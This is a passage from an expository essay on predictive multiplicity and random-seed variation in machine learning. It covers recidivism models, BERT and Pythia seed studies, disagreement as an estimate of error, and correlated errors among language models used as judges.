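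In predictions of violent reoffending, ambiguity was higher for African Americans (72.9%) than for white people (37.2%). *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extended the measures to models that predict probabilities. For predictions of rearrest, it found an ambiguity of 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for African Americans. Which group is most exposed to the choice of model therefore seems to depend on the data and the kind of prediction.

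Marx and colleagues used an optimisation method that searches the whole class of linear models, including many that ordinary training would never return, so none of these figures measures the effect of a seed. When they trained 1,100 models in a standard way with different settings, the ambiguity was only 10% and the discrepancy 7%. Changing only the seed may have even less effect, since the linear image classifier that Jordan trained repeatedly hardly varied in accuracy. Someone who thinks that nearby alternatives threaten knowledge should care more about the 10% than the 44%, because a model that no training run would produce isn't a nearby alternative.

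### Prisoners, prices and the AI Act

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found much less conflict in Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Singh and Castillo built 78 scoring models with similar accuracy from records of 17,542 releases. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of them. Similar accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this much agreement. By their formula, if 78 models were each wrong about 35% of people, two of them picked at random could agree on as few as 54% of people on average.

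The disagreements mostly concerned people whose scores were close to the threshold for "recidivist". Singh and Castillo suggest that it also helped to require that no model lower a person's risk score because of an unfavourable factor, and that all models have similarly small differences in error rates between demographic groups. For the remaining disagreements, they recommend using the lowest of the models' risk scores, to give the prisoner the benefit of the doubt.

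Models can disagree more when they forecast values over time. In *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained 19 kinds of network on 11 datasets and kept the models whose error was within 5% of the best. In one forecast of the Bitcoin price over the following week, 75 of 173 models predicted a rise and 98 predicted a fall. In a forecast of electricity demand in Queensland, 165 models predicted that demand would peak in the evening and 167 predicted the next morning.

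At least one model predicted a rise while another predicted a fall at 80% of the time steps, on average. That figure is high partly because, with so many models, a single differing prediction is enough to count as a conflict. About 20% of models typically predicted the opposite direction from the majority, so two models picked at random would disagree on the direction at most about a third of the time. Albini and colleagues varied the networks' design and settings as well as the seed, so we can't tell from these results how much of the conflict came from the seed.

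The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some that screen job applicants, to document "degrees of accuracy for specific persons", but doesn't explain how to measure this. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose the conflict ratio, the share of comparably accurate models that disagree with the majority about a person. They want developers to report this ratio and the proportion of people for whom it exceeds a chosen level. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

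For an ill patient with a lesion and no mark, 20 of the 100 scan classifiers output "disease" and 80 output "no disease", so the conflict ratio is 0.2. This disagreement would be a useful warning to a doctor, although the majority is wrong. If the same patient were scanned at the original hospital, the scan would have the mark and the ratio would be 0.

Frohnapfel and colleagues also found that changing seeds and settings doesn't reveal all the conflict between models' predictions. They created artificial data in which half the cases were truly ambiguous, then trained 10,000 decision trees on it with different seeds and settings. This left much of the conflict undetected. Training just 200 trees, each on a different random sample of the data, revealed far more. An experiment on American survey data about employment gave a similar result. So a study that varies only the seed may underestimate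 how much a prediction depends on arbitrary choices. But resampling wouldn't help the original hospital, because the lesion and the mark would still occur together in every sample.

### From different predictions to different features

Conflicting predictions are weak evidence that two networks rely on different features, because networks that rely on the same features may draw the line between classes in slightly different places and so disagree about a difficult case. Classifiers can also agree while relying on different features. At the original hospital, ambiguity and discrepancy are both zero even though twenty classifiers use the lesion and eighty use the mark.

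To find out whether models use different features, researchers have to inspect the models or change the input and observe the effect. Linear models are easy to inspect because their weights show how much each feature counts. In the COMPAS data, the best linear model gave almost no weight to whether the charge was a minor one. The model with the highest discrepancy, whose error rate was about one percentage point higher, gave this nearly as much weight as being over 45. The two models also differed in their predictions. In Catalonia, the weights varied widely across the 78 models too, but most predictions stayed the same. Weights need careful interpretation when features tend to occur together, since one feature may stand in for another.

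To find out which features a neural network uses, researchers usually have to change its input. The clearest example from D'Amour and colleagues used hospital records from 703,782 American patients. Their networks predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Most patients have a routine blood test in the morning, while those who need closer monitoring have extra tests at other times. A network could therefore rely on when tests were done and which ones were ordered, a shortcut that might fail at a hospital with a different routine.

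The researchers trained 15 networks, using five seeds for each of three designs, and all did about equally well on ordinary test data. They then shifted the times in the records and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. The networks did worse on the altered records, and their results varied more. Of two networks with the same design but different seeds, one was far more sensitive to the alterations than the other. Most of the decisions that changed in one were different from those that changed in the other.

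In this experiment, the researchers changed the hospital's routine in the data but kept the patients' outcomes the same, so the results show a difference in what the networks relied on. The comparison is imperfect because kidney function varies during the day and the removed tests contained some real medical information. But the time of day wasn't necessary for good performance, since a network trained without it did just as well on ordinary data.

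Both networks in the comparison used the shortcut, and the seed affected how strongly they relied on it. This is a smaller difference than one network using the lesion and the other using the mark, and it makes the question about knowledge harder to answer for a network as a whole. Suppose a network relies mostly on a patient's test results and partly on when the tests took place. If the results alone would have led to the same correct prediction, the shortcut did no harm in that case. But for a patient close to the threshold, the timing of a test could change the prediction, and the seed could determine how much that timing counts.

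## How far the seed changes a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts missing or upcoming tokens in a text, which are mostly words or parts of words. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict tokens in a huge collection of text. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a much smaller set of examples for a particular task. Each stage involves its own random choices. Fine-tuning takes little enough computation that researchers can repeat it hundreds of times with different seeds, but they have repeated pretraining far less often, and hardly ever for large models.

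### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known seed experiment on language used BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On held-out examples from the same collection, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies typically gave the same answer on 93.1% of them.

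A model can do well on this collection by answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first. This shortcut works for "Finally she turned back to him" and "She turned to him", but not for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". McCoy and colleagues therefore tested the copies on HANS, which includes many sentences for which such shortcuts fail. Guessing would get half of them right.

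| Sentences that share their words but differ in meaning | Worst copy | Average | Best copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive turned into active | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All five constructions tested | 5% | 28% | 55% |

Noise can't explain these differences. The standard deviation on swapped sentences was 17 percentage points. If the copies' errors had been independent, as Jordan found for photographs, their scores would have varied that much only on a test of about five questions.

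But the luckiest copies were not comparable to the lesion classifiers. The best one was right only 55% of the time overall, and none could handle passives. The seed affected how much a copy relied on the shortcut, but most copies still relied on it heavily. The copies may nevertheless fall into two distinct groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later researchers found the copies that did relatively well on these sentences and those that failed in separate basins, which are regions of low loss separated by higher loss. Someone who equates the method with the trained network could therefore argue that the hundred copies used two methods.

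McCoy and colleagues contrast BERT with people, who learn much the same grammar even though they hear very different sentences as children. In Goldman's terms, the way children learn grammar seems to be a reliable second-order process, unlike fine-tuning BERT on this collection.

Using a larger model doesn't always reduce the variation between seeds. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another task. After he allowed for noise, the estimated standard deviation in accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Seeds can also matter a lot in recent fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one recipe with different seeds and tested each resulting model on 1,000 questions. The scores varied between runs about twice as much as the sampling error, the uncertainty from having picked those particular questions. Independent errors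 alone could account for no more than the sampling error, so some runs must really have been better than others.

### Forty-five new pretraining runs

McCoy and colleagues guessed that the copies would have differed even more if pretraining had been repeated too. Testing this is expensive. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of language models for research on how training works, with only one copy of each model. The paper estimated that training with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million, which it called "ruinously expensive".

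Two years later, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs with new seeds for the smaller Pythia models, nine at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, or weights. The seed set both the starting weights and how the training texts were divided into batches.

In most runs, accuracy rose at about the same stages of training and reached similar levels, and the networks came to represent information such as parts of speech in similar ways. The only two exceptions, both at 410 million parameters, had a sudden spike in loss and a fall in accuracy. Statistics of their weights were unusual well before the accuracy dropped. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance from those statistics.

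The networks agreed less about individual questions than about overall scores. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For networks of the same size answering multiple-choice questions, κ was about 0.5 at the end of training. If there are four options and chance agreement is 25%, this means that two networks chose the same answer 62.5% of the time. These are small models that often have to guess, so many of the disagreements probably concern questions that neither network could answer reliably.

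Some weaknesses appear with every seed. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined nine of the runs at 160 million parameters. Early in training, all nine did worse than chance at a task involving a repeated name, and replacing the repeated name with a different one reduced the problem in every run. As with the kidney networks, the runs had the same fault to different degrees, with accuracy at the lowest point ranging from 14.7% to 36.3%.

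*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on many grammatical phenomena under various training conditions, using a learning score from 0 to 1. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but in a tenth of the cases the gap was 0.16 or more. An average over many abilities can therefore look stable even when a few of them depend heavily on the seed.

### The words on which runs agree

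A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can compare two models without waiting for them to give different answers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, did this for five of the ten Pythia seeds at each size. If the models give the next token w the probabilities p(w) and q(w), the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

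KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)].

Suppose one model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.2, and a second gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The divergence is only 0.04 bits. If the second model instead gave them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence would be 1.2 bits.

Fehlauer and colleagues found that agreement between language models trained with different seeds goes through four phases. At first the models agree because they all treat every token as about equally likely. Between about steps 16 and 256, they learn how common each token is and become much more alike. They then start to use the surrounding text in different ways and become less alike until about step 2,000. After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest hardly do. The models' predictions keep improving throughout, even during the phase when the models become less alike.

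By the end of training, the models agree most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agree less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they agree even less than they did before training. Much of what we would count as a model's knowledge of the world involves names and other words on which the models agree less. So if we count other seeds as close possibilities, the seed threatens a model's knowledge of obscure facts more than its knowledge of basic grammar. But this measure doesn't distinguish ignorance from a free choice between words, since two models may give different probabilities to "big" and "large" without disagreeing about any facts.

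The 410-million-parameter sample also included seed 3, one of the two unstable runs that van der Wal and colleagues identified, so typical runs of that size may agree more than these results suggest.

### Runs with billions of parameters

In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and found that changing the seed could change accuracy on common benchmarks by 2 to 4%. Scores on many tests varied widely across eight runs of one design, and still did when Allen-Zhu kept the data order fixed and changed only the starting weights. Scores on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, were relatively stable. Models of this size only guessed on simple problems that required combining two facts, so small differences between them on reasoning tests may not mean much.

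Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) repeated pretraining at a larger scale in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the starting weights. They report that the standard deviation between seeds was generally well below the 95% confidence interval for a single model's score. But that interval extends nearly two standard errors each way, so one standard error is a fairer comparison. We can calculate it from the final average score and the number of questions.

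| Benchmark | Questions | Final average score | Standard deviation between seeds | One standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 points | 0.46 points |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 points | 4.1 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied difficult tasks) | 6,511 | 29.1% | 0.87 points | 0.56 points |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.57 points | 0.37 points |

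All ten models may have been equally good at HellaSwag and COPA, but their scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard varied more than independent errors can explain. The MMLU result is hard to interpret because the models scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and a model that favours one answer letter would gain or lose points for reasons unrelated to knowledge. The differences on BIG-Bench Hard are better evidence that the seed affected what the models could do, though typically by less than a point. None of these scores shows which features the models used.

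### Abilities that appear suddenly

Another limitation is that the 7-billion-parameter runs stopped early. When Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on similar data, its MMLU score jumped after about 800 billion tokens, nearly four times as many as each of the ten repeated runs received. The choice of seed may affect scores most around such jumps.

Researchers debate why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that a jump can come from a gradual change in the odds that a model learns the ability. At a given size, some seeds produce a model with the ability and others don't. The share of successful seeds rises smoothly with size, but someone who trains only one model at each size sees failure followed by success.

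One experiment by Zhao and colleagues closely resembles the invented hospital. They trained small networks to turn statements into questions in artificial English. To turn "The girl who has eaten can sing" into a question, we move "can" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A simpler rule is to move the first auxiliary verb, which gives "Has the girl who eaten can sing?" In the training data, every example of question formation fitted both rules. Other sentences in the data encouraged one rule or the other, and the researchers varied the proportions.

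When 90% of those other sentences favoured the correct rule, most of 80 six-layer networks got every unfamiliar question right, but some got every one wrong. The seed determined which rule a network learned, so the networks that learned the correct one were as lucky as the lesion classifiers. Even when all the other sentences favoured the correct rule, some seeds led to the wrong one. Three-layer networks clustered around 70%, apparently because they were too small to learn either rule properly. In this case, the seed's effect was more like a choice between two rules in the larger networks.

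Repeating the pretraining of real language models would have taken too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues took models from the Qwen2.5 family, randomised the weights near the output, and trained them further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 runs per mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, the runs with half a billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near zero because the models never learned to answer in the required form, and the other scored 25% or more. With 1.5 billion parameters, all the runs learned the form. The loss on the training text varied smoothly between seeds and formed a single cluster, so the split was not visible in the loss.

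The seed can also affect when an ability appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Pythia seeds at each of the five sizes on continuing a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to do it. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models at each size did, but at different points in training. The ability appeared when a model learned suitable attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it uses for each prediction. Copying these patterns into a version of the model saved just before the ability appeared recovered most of the improvement.

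For such an ability, whether the seed matters depends on when training stops. If training continues long enough, a large enough model learns the ability with every seed. If it stops earlier, developers may get a model that can't yet continue the sequence but would have learned to a few thousand steps later. Baherwani and colleagues note that their tasks are elementary, and leave open whether this holds for larger models and more complex abilities.

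### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can also compute an answer differently without either using a shortcut. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. They used a dial with 59 numbers and examined networks that answered every held-out sum correctly.

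Both methods start by placing the numbers around a circle. In the clock method, the network adds the angles of the two numbers and reads off where the total lands. In the pizza method, it takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. On a twelve-hour dial, any pair whose halfway point is on the line joining 1 and 7 adds up to 2, as 8 + 6, 11 + 3 and 0 + 2 do. The network can find the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the halfway point.

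The pizza method has a weakness with numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The halfway point for 4 + 10 is the centre of the circle, but so is the halfway point for 1 + 7, which has a different answer. The difference also appears in the formulas for how strongly each method supports an answer c to the sum a + b:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is a multiple of the angle between neighbouring numbers. The extra factor in the pizza formula approaches zero when a and b are nearly opposite. Networks make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is opposite on one is closer together on another. In one pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of sums, and three circles together gave it for 91.4%.

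Zhong and colleagues found that which of the two methods a network uses depends mostly on its width and on how much it can use attention, although the starting weights, which the seed sets, also have some influence. Some networks seem to combine the two methods, and others use neither.

There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums, so a network can be tested on all of them. If it gets every one right, its answers are reliable whichever of the two methods the seed led it to use.

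It is also debatable whether these are two distinct methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several partial clues, and differ only in the details. On Lyons's account, the networks would use the same type of process at one level of description and different types at another. The choice of level doesn't matter for modular addition, since both types are perfectly reliable.

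### Models that nobody trains twice

Researchers still often train a model once and draw conclusions from the result. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether language models benefit from first training on artificial sequences of symbols. Its main experiments use single runs because of the cost. In a check with three seeds, the average benefit was almost the same each time, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) found that the benefit of this kind of training could vary unexpectedly widely across three runs of the same setup, in both small and larger models.

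Developers rarely repeat the full pretraining of their largest models, so nobody has measured how much these models vary between seeds. We can only extrapolate from smaller models, and the evidence is mixed. Larger Pythia models agree more across seeds by the end of training and acquire simple abilities earlier and more reliably, and the larger Qwen model always learned the answer format. But the larger BERT was less stable in fine-tuning, the only unstable Pythia runs were at the largest size tested, and the question-forming networks split into two groups only when they were big enough to learn a rule. Larger models may vary less between seeds in abilities that the training data clearly rewards, but not in rules that the data leaves open.

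Even a few repeated runs could miss the effect of the seed. If one seed in five led a model to learn a different rule, three runs would all miss it about 51% of the time, and ten runs would all miss it about 11% of the time. A single run can't show a split at all, so there is no measured rate of bad seeds for the largest models. That rate matters to people who think other seeds bear on what a model knows, while those who disagree can judge the existing model by testing it directly.

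## What agreement among independently trained models shows

Several companies have built large language models of similar ability, and the models often give the same answers. People tend to find this agreement reassuring, as they do when two doctors separately reach the same diagnosis. Developers of smaller networks can make a similar comparison by training with several random seeds.

The case for trusting agreement assumes that models make mistakes independently. Suppose three lesion classifiers are each wrong about 6% of unmarked scans, and a mistake by one does not make a mistake by another more likely. All three will be wrong about the same scan only 0.06³ of the time, or about once in 4,600 scans. Agreement is even stronger evidence when there are many possible answers, because models that make mistakes independently will usually give different wrong answers. But this shows at most that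 the shared answer is right, not that the models relied on sound features to reach it. If something leads the models to make the same mistakes, neither conclusion follows.

### Disagreement as an estimate of error

If two networks each get a third of their test images wrong, they may disagree about none of the images or about as many as two-thirds of them, depending on how far their mistakes coincide. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that the rate of disagreement is usually close to the error rate itself. Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal had already found this for networks trained on separate sets of images. Jiang and colleagues found that it also roughly holds for networks trained on the same images with different seeds. These are their averages for networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs:

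| What differed between the two runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Counting disagreements doesn't require knowing the right answers, so developers could use this result to estimate a network's error on new, unlabelled images.

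Jiang and colleagues proved that the rate at which two runs disagree equals the error rate of a single run, on average, if the runs are calibrated as a group. This means that the share of runs giving an answer matches how often that answer is right. For example, if 80% of calibrated runs label each scan in a group "disease", then 80% of those patients are ill. Two runs picked at random disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of the scans. A single run mislabels on average 20% of the ill patients and 80% of the healthy ones, so its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. Jordan's formula for the noise between seeds relied on the same condition.

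In practice, the disagreement rate can be a poor estimate of the error rate. The ResNet-50 models that D'Amour and colleagues trained disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs but misclassified 24%, so a developer who used disagreement to estimate error would have expected 84% accuracy instead of the actual 76%.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration was worse for images on which the networks disagreed more, and worse overall on a collection that included photographs from another source. Developers therefore can't assume that the networks are calibrated on unfamiliar data. To check, they would need the correct labels, which would let them measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Kirsch and Gal also found that error still rose almost linearly with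 disagreement, which the theory of calibration doesn't explain.

The invented hospital's classifiers are badly calibrated as a group. On its own scans, all hundred classifiers never disagree, but 5% of their answers are wrong. For clinics without marks, suppose again that the mark classifiers always output "no disease" and that the lesion classifiers correctly classify 94% of ill patients and 94% of healthy ones. Two classifiers picked at random then disagree on roughly 15% of scans, while the average error is 37%.

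### Agreement on unfamiliar data

Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement also came close to error under some changes of data, such as from photographs to paintings, but not under others. Later work looked for a more dependable pattern. Miller and colleagues had observed that if we plot many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on a particular kind of new data, the points often lie close to a straight line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, plotted how often pairs of neural networks agreed on the two kinds of data. When accuracy followed a line, agreement followed nearly the same one:

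Φ⁻¹(new) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar) + b.

Here "new" and "familiar" are accuracies, or rates of agreement, on the two kinds of data. Φ⁻¹ rescales percentages using the bell curve, turning 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1. Developers can work out a and b from agreement on unlabelled data, then use the same line to predict accuracy. For one collection of satellite images, the line fitted to agreement had a = 0.954 and b = −0.121. It predicts that a network with 60% accuracy on familiar images will get about 55% on new ones. The line fitted to the networks' actual accuracies gives 53%.

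The match between the two lines occurs only in neural networks, and Baek and colleagues don't claim that it always holds. It failed for images of cancer tissue, where a line explained only about a quarter of the variation in either accuracy or agreement. Developers could still have seen from the unlabelled images that agreement didn't follow a line, and so known not to trust the prediction.

Shortcuts can make models agree more than their accuracy warrants, a failure that is harder to notice. In *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), Liang, Mao and colleagues trained 500 models on each of six datasets. In some of these, models could use the background as a shortcut because most cats were photographed indoors and most dogs outdoors. Typically 90% of the training pictures fitted this pattern, but only half of the test pictures did. On these datasets, agreement systematically overestimated the models'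 accuracy. On datasets where one group was rare but there was no such shortcut, agreement and accuracy matched almost perfectly.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on the same shortcut to varying degrees and therefore made similar mistakes. The models differed in architecture, settings and length of training, but these differences were not enough to make their errors independent. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes another case where agreement between models can fail to match their accuracy. Researchers divided images by how blue they were to change the balance between rare and dominant features. Their theory predicts that this change will make agreement and accuracy differ.

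For fine-tuned models, the source of randomness also affects how well agreement predicts accuracy. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared copies of one pretrained model that differed in only one respect. On damaged photographs, predictions of accuracy were off by an average of 15% of its true value when the copies started with different random weights in the final layer, 37% when only the order of the data differed, and 36% when each copy trained on a different random tenth of the data. In the last two cases, the copies kept agreeing on unfamiliar images even as their accuracy fell. On language tasks, models fine-tuned from different pretrained models could also give good predictions.

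### Two classifiers and an unmarked scan

Suppose the hospital's developers have two classifiers that both rely on the lesion or both rely on the mark, but they don't know which. They run both on an unmarked scan and learn only whether the answers match. If both classifiers rely on the lesion and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7%.

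If both rely on the mark, and their errors are also independent, they agree

0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5%

of the time. One agreement therefore favours the lesion by 88.7 to 50.5, or about 1.8 to 1. If the developers began with a 20% probability that both classifiers rely on the lesion, one agreement raises it to about 31%, and ten in a row raise it to nearly 99%.

But two classifiers that rely on the mark would not make independent errors. Neither finds a mark, so both output "no disease" and agree every time. One agreement is therefore slightly more likely if the classifiers rely on the mark (100%) than if they rely on the lesion (88.7%), and ten in a row lower the probability that they rely on the lesion from 20% to about 7%. This calculation uses the same ten agreements as the previous one and changes only the assumption about shared errors.

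Two lesion classifiers probably would not make independent errors either. Many of their mistakes would be ill patients whom both missed because they had no visible lesion. If all their mistakes coincided, they too would always agree, and the developers would learn nothing from their agreement.

The developers could learn more from which answer the classifiers agree on. Two classifiers that rely on the mark would both label an unmarked scan "no disease", so if both label it "disease", they rely on something else. Agreement on "no disease" is evidence that they rely on the mark, because two classifiers that rely on the lesion would both give that answer for only about half of the scans.

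Disagreement between models can also reveal a problem, even when the correct diagnoses are unknown. If the developers trained ten classifiers with different seeds, they would have an 89% chance of getting at least one lesion classifier and one mark classifier, and the two would disagree on 46% of unmarked scans. However, a majority vote of the ten would usually match the mark classifiers.

### Shared mistakes in language models

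*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among wrong answers at random. Across 349 models and another 12,032 questions, which had more options each, the average was 42%, compared with an expected 13%.

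Shared mistakes can make an agreed answer much less trustworthy. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and they agree on a wrong answer on about 1.3%. An agreed answer is therefore right 98% of the time. Now suppose the models tend to fail on the same questions. Both are wrong on 12% of questions, and they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those. They then agree on the right answer for 72% of questions and on a wrong one for 7.2%, so an agreed answer is right only 91% of the time.

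Models can make the same mistakes even if they rely on different features. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer will count as sharing an error. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it was an attractive one. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked its answer key for estimation problems and concluded that faulty entries were not the main reason different models erred in the same direction. It also found that one model's repeated answers to a question varied independently around an average that was itself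 off. Asking one model many times therefore seems to provide independent evidence but doesn't correct the error its answers share.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same basic architecture in the second collection. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. This may be partly because accurate models make fewer mistakes unique to them, so a larger share of their errors comes from tempting wrong options and faulty answer keys.

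Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) report the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure of agreement that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so high agreement between them is expected. Like Cohen's kappa, the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance, but it calculates that agreement from the probability each model gives to the right answers. It also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

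Goel and colleagues used the measure to study language models as judges of other models' answers. Nine judges marked answers from 39 models without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. The correlation arose partly because the similar models were also more accurate, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A judge that shares a model's mistake will mark it as correct, so its approval is weak evidence that the answer is right.

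Choosing judges from different companies doesn't necessarily help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested judges that had to pick the better of two answers. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as between different versions of Google's Gemini (0.40). If k judges are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, a standard formula makes their average worth about

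k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For the six leading models together, ρ was 0.44, so they were worth only about 1.9. The correlation between a leading model and a model with downloadable weights was just 0.07. That is much closer to independence, but some of it may come from weaker judges making extra mistakes of their own, which hardly makes them better witnesses.

Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, far more than the pairwise correlations predicted. The gap remained when the group included only one model from each company's family.

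Models' errors in forecasting are strongly correlated too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. This figure probably exaggerates how similarly the models reason, because good forecasters who work separately will still be wrong in the same direction when an event is unpredictable.

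### The same answer from different features

All hundred classifiers are wrong about the same 5% of the original hospital's scans, though twenty use the lesion and eighty use the mark. This is a counterexample to an argument by Robert Geirhos and others, which Goel and colleagues cite, that mistakes can show whether models have similar internal mechanisms because similar mechanisms produce similar mistakes.

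In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) use the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for cases where equally accurate models give the same answer to the same input but base it on different features. They trained networks in pools of 100 on five datasets, including spoken letters, handwritten digits and photographs. They varied only the starting weights in some pools, only the order of the data in others, and only the dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, in others.

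To compare the features behind two networks' answers, they used attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to an answer. For each input that both networks put in the same class, they listed each network's k highest-scoring features and calculated

overlap = (features on both lists) / k.

If each list contains a tenth of all the features, two random lists would have an overlap of 10% on average.

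On the three datasets without photographs, the lists generally overlapped less when the starting weights varied than when the order of the data or the dropout did. On the two collections of photographs, the source of randomness mattered less. Having many equally good networks didn't imply much variety among them. On the datasets without photographs, varying the starting weights often left fewer networks close to the best accuracy, but those networks disagreed more in both their answers and their attributions.

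Apicella and colleagues warn that low overlap doesn't prove that two networks work differently inside. Attribution methods can give different results for the same network and input, so some of the variation may come from the method. Features that occur together can also lower the overlap. For example, two networks might detect the same pen stroke in a handwritten digit but give their highest scores to different, neighbouring pixels.

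High overlap between two models' attributions doesn't show that a feature is sound, since two classifiers that rely on a mark in the corner of the image would both have their highest scores there. If the attributions highlighted different parts of the same scan, such as a lesion and the mark, that would be a good reason to investigate. But it wouldn't show which feature will still work elsewhere, or even whether either network depends on the part with the high scores.

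### Whether capable models converge on reality

Some researchers expect such differences to fade as models improve. Huh and colleagues (2024), cited by Fehlauer and colleagues, make a strong version of this claim. They argue that models of all kinds, including those trained on images and those trained on text, will converge on the same true "platonic" representations. A representation is the pattern of activity a network produces for an input, and "platonic" refers to Plato's view that a single reality lies behind appearances. If they are right, agreement among capable models might show that the models have learned features of the world rather than accidents of their training.

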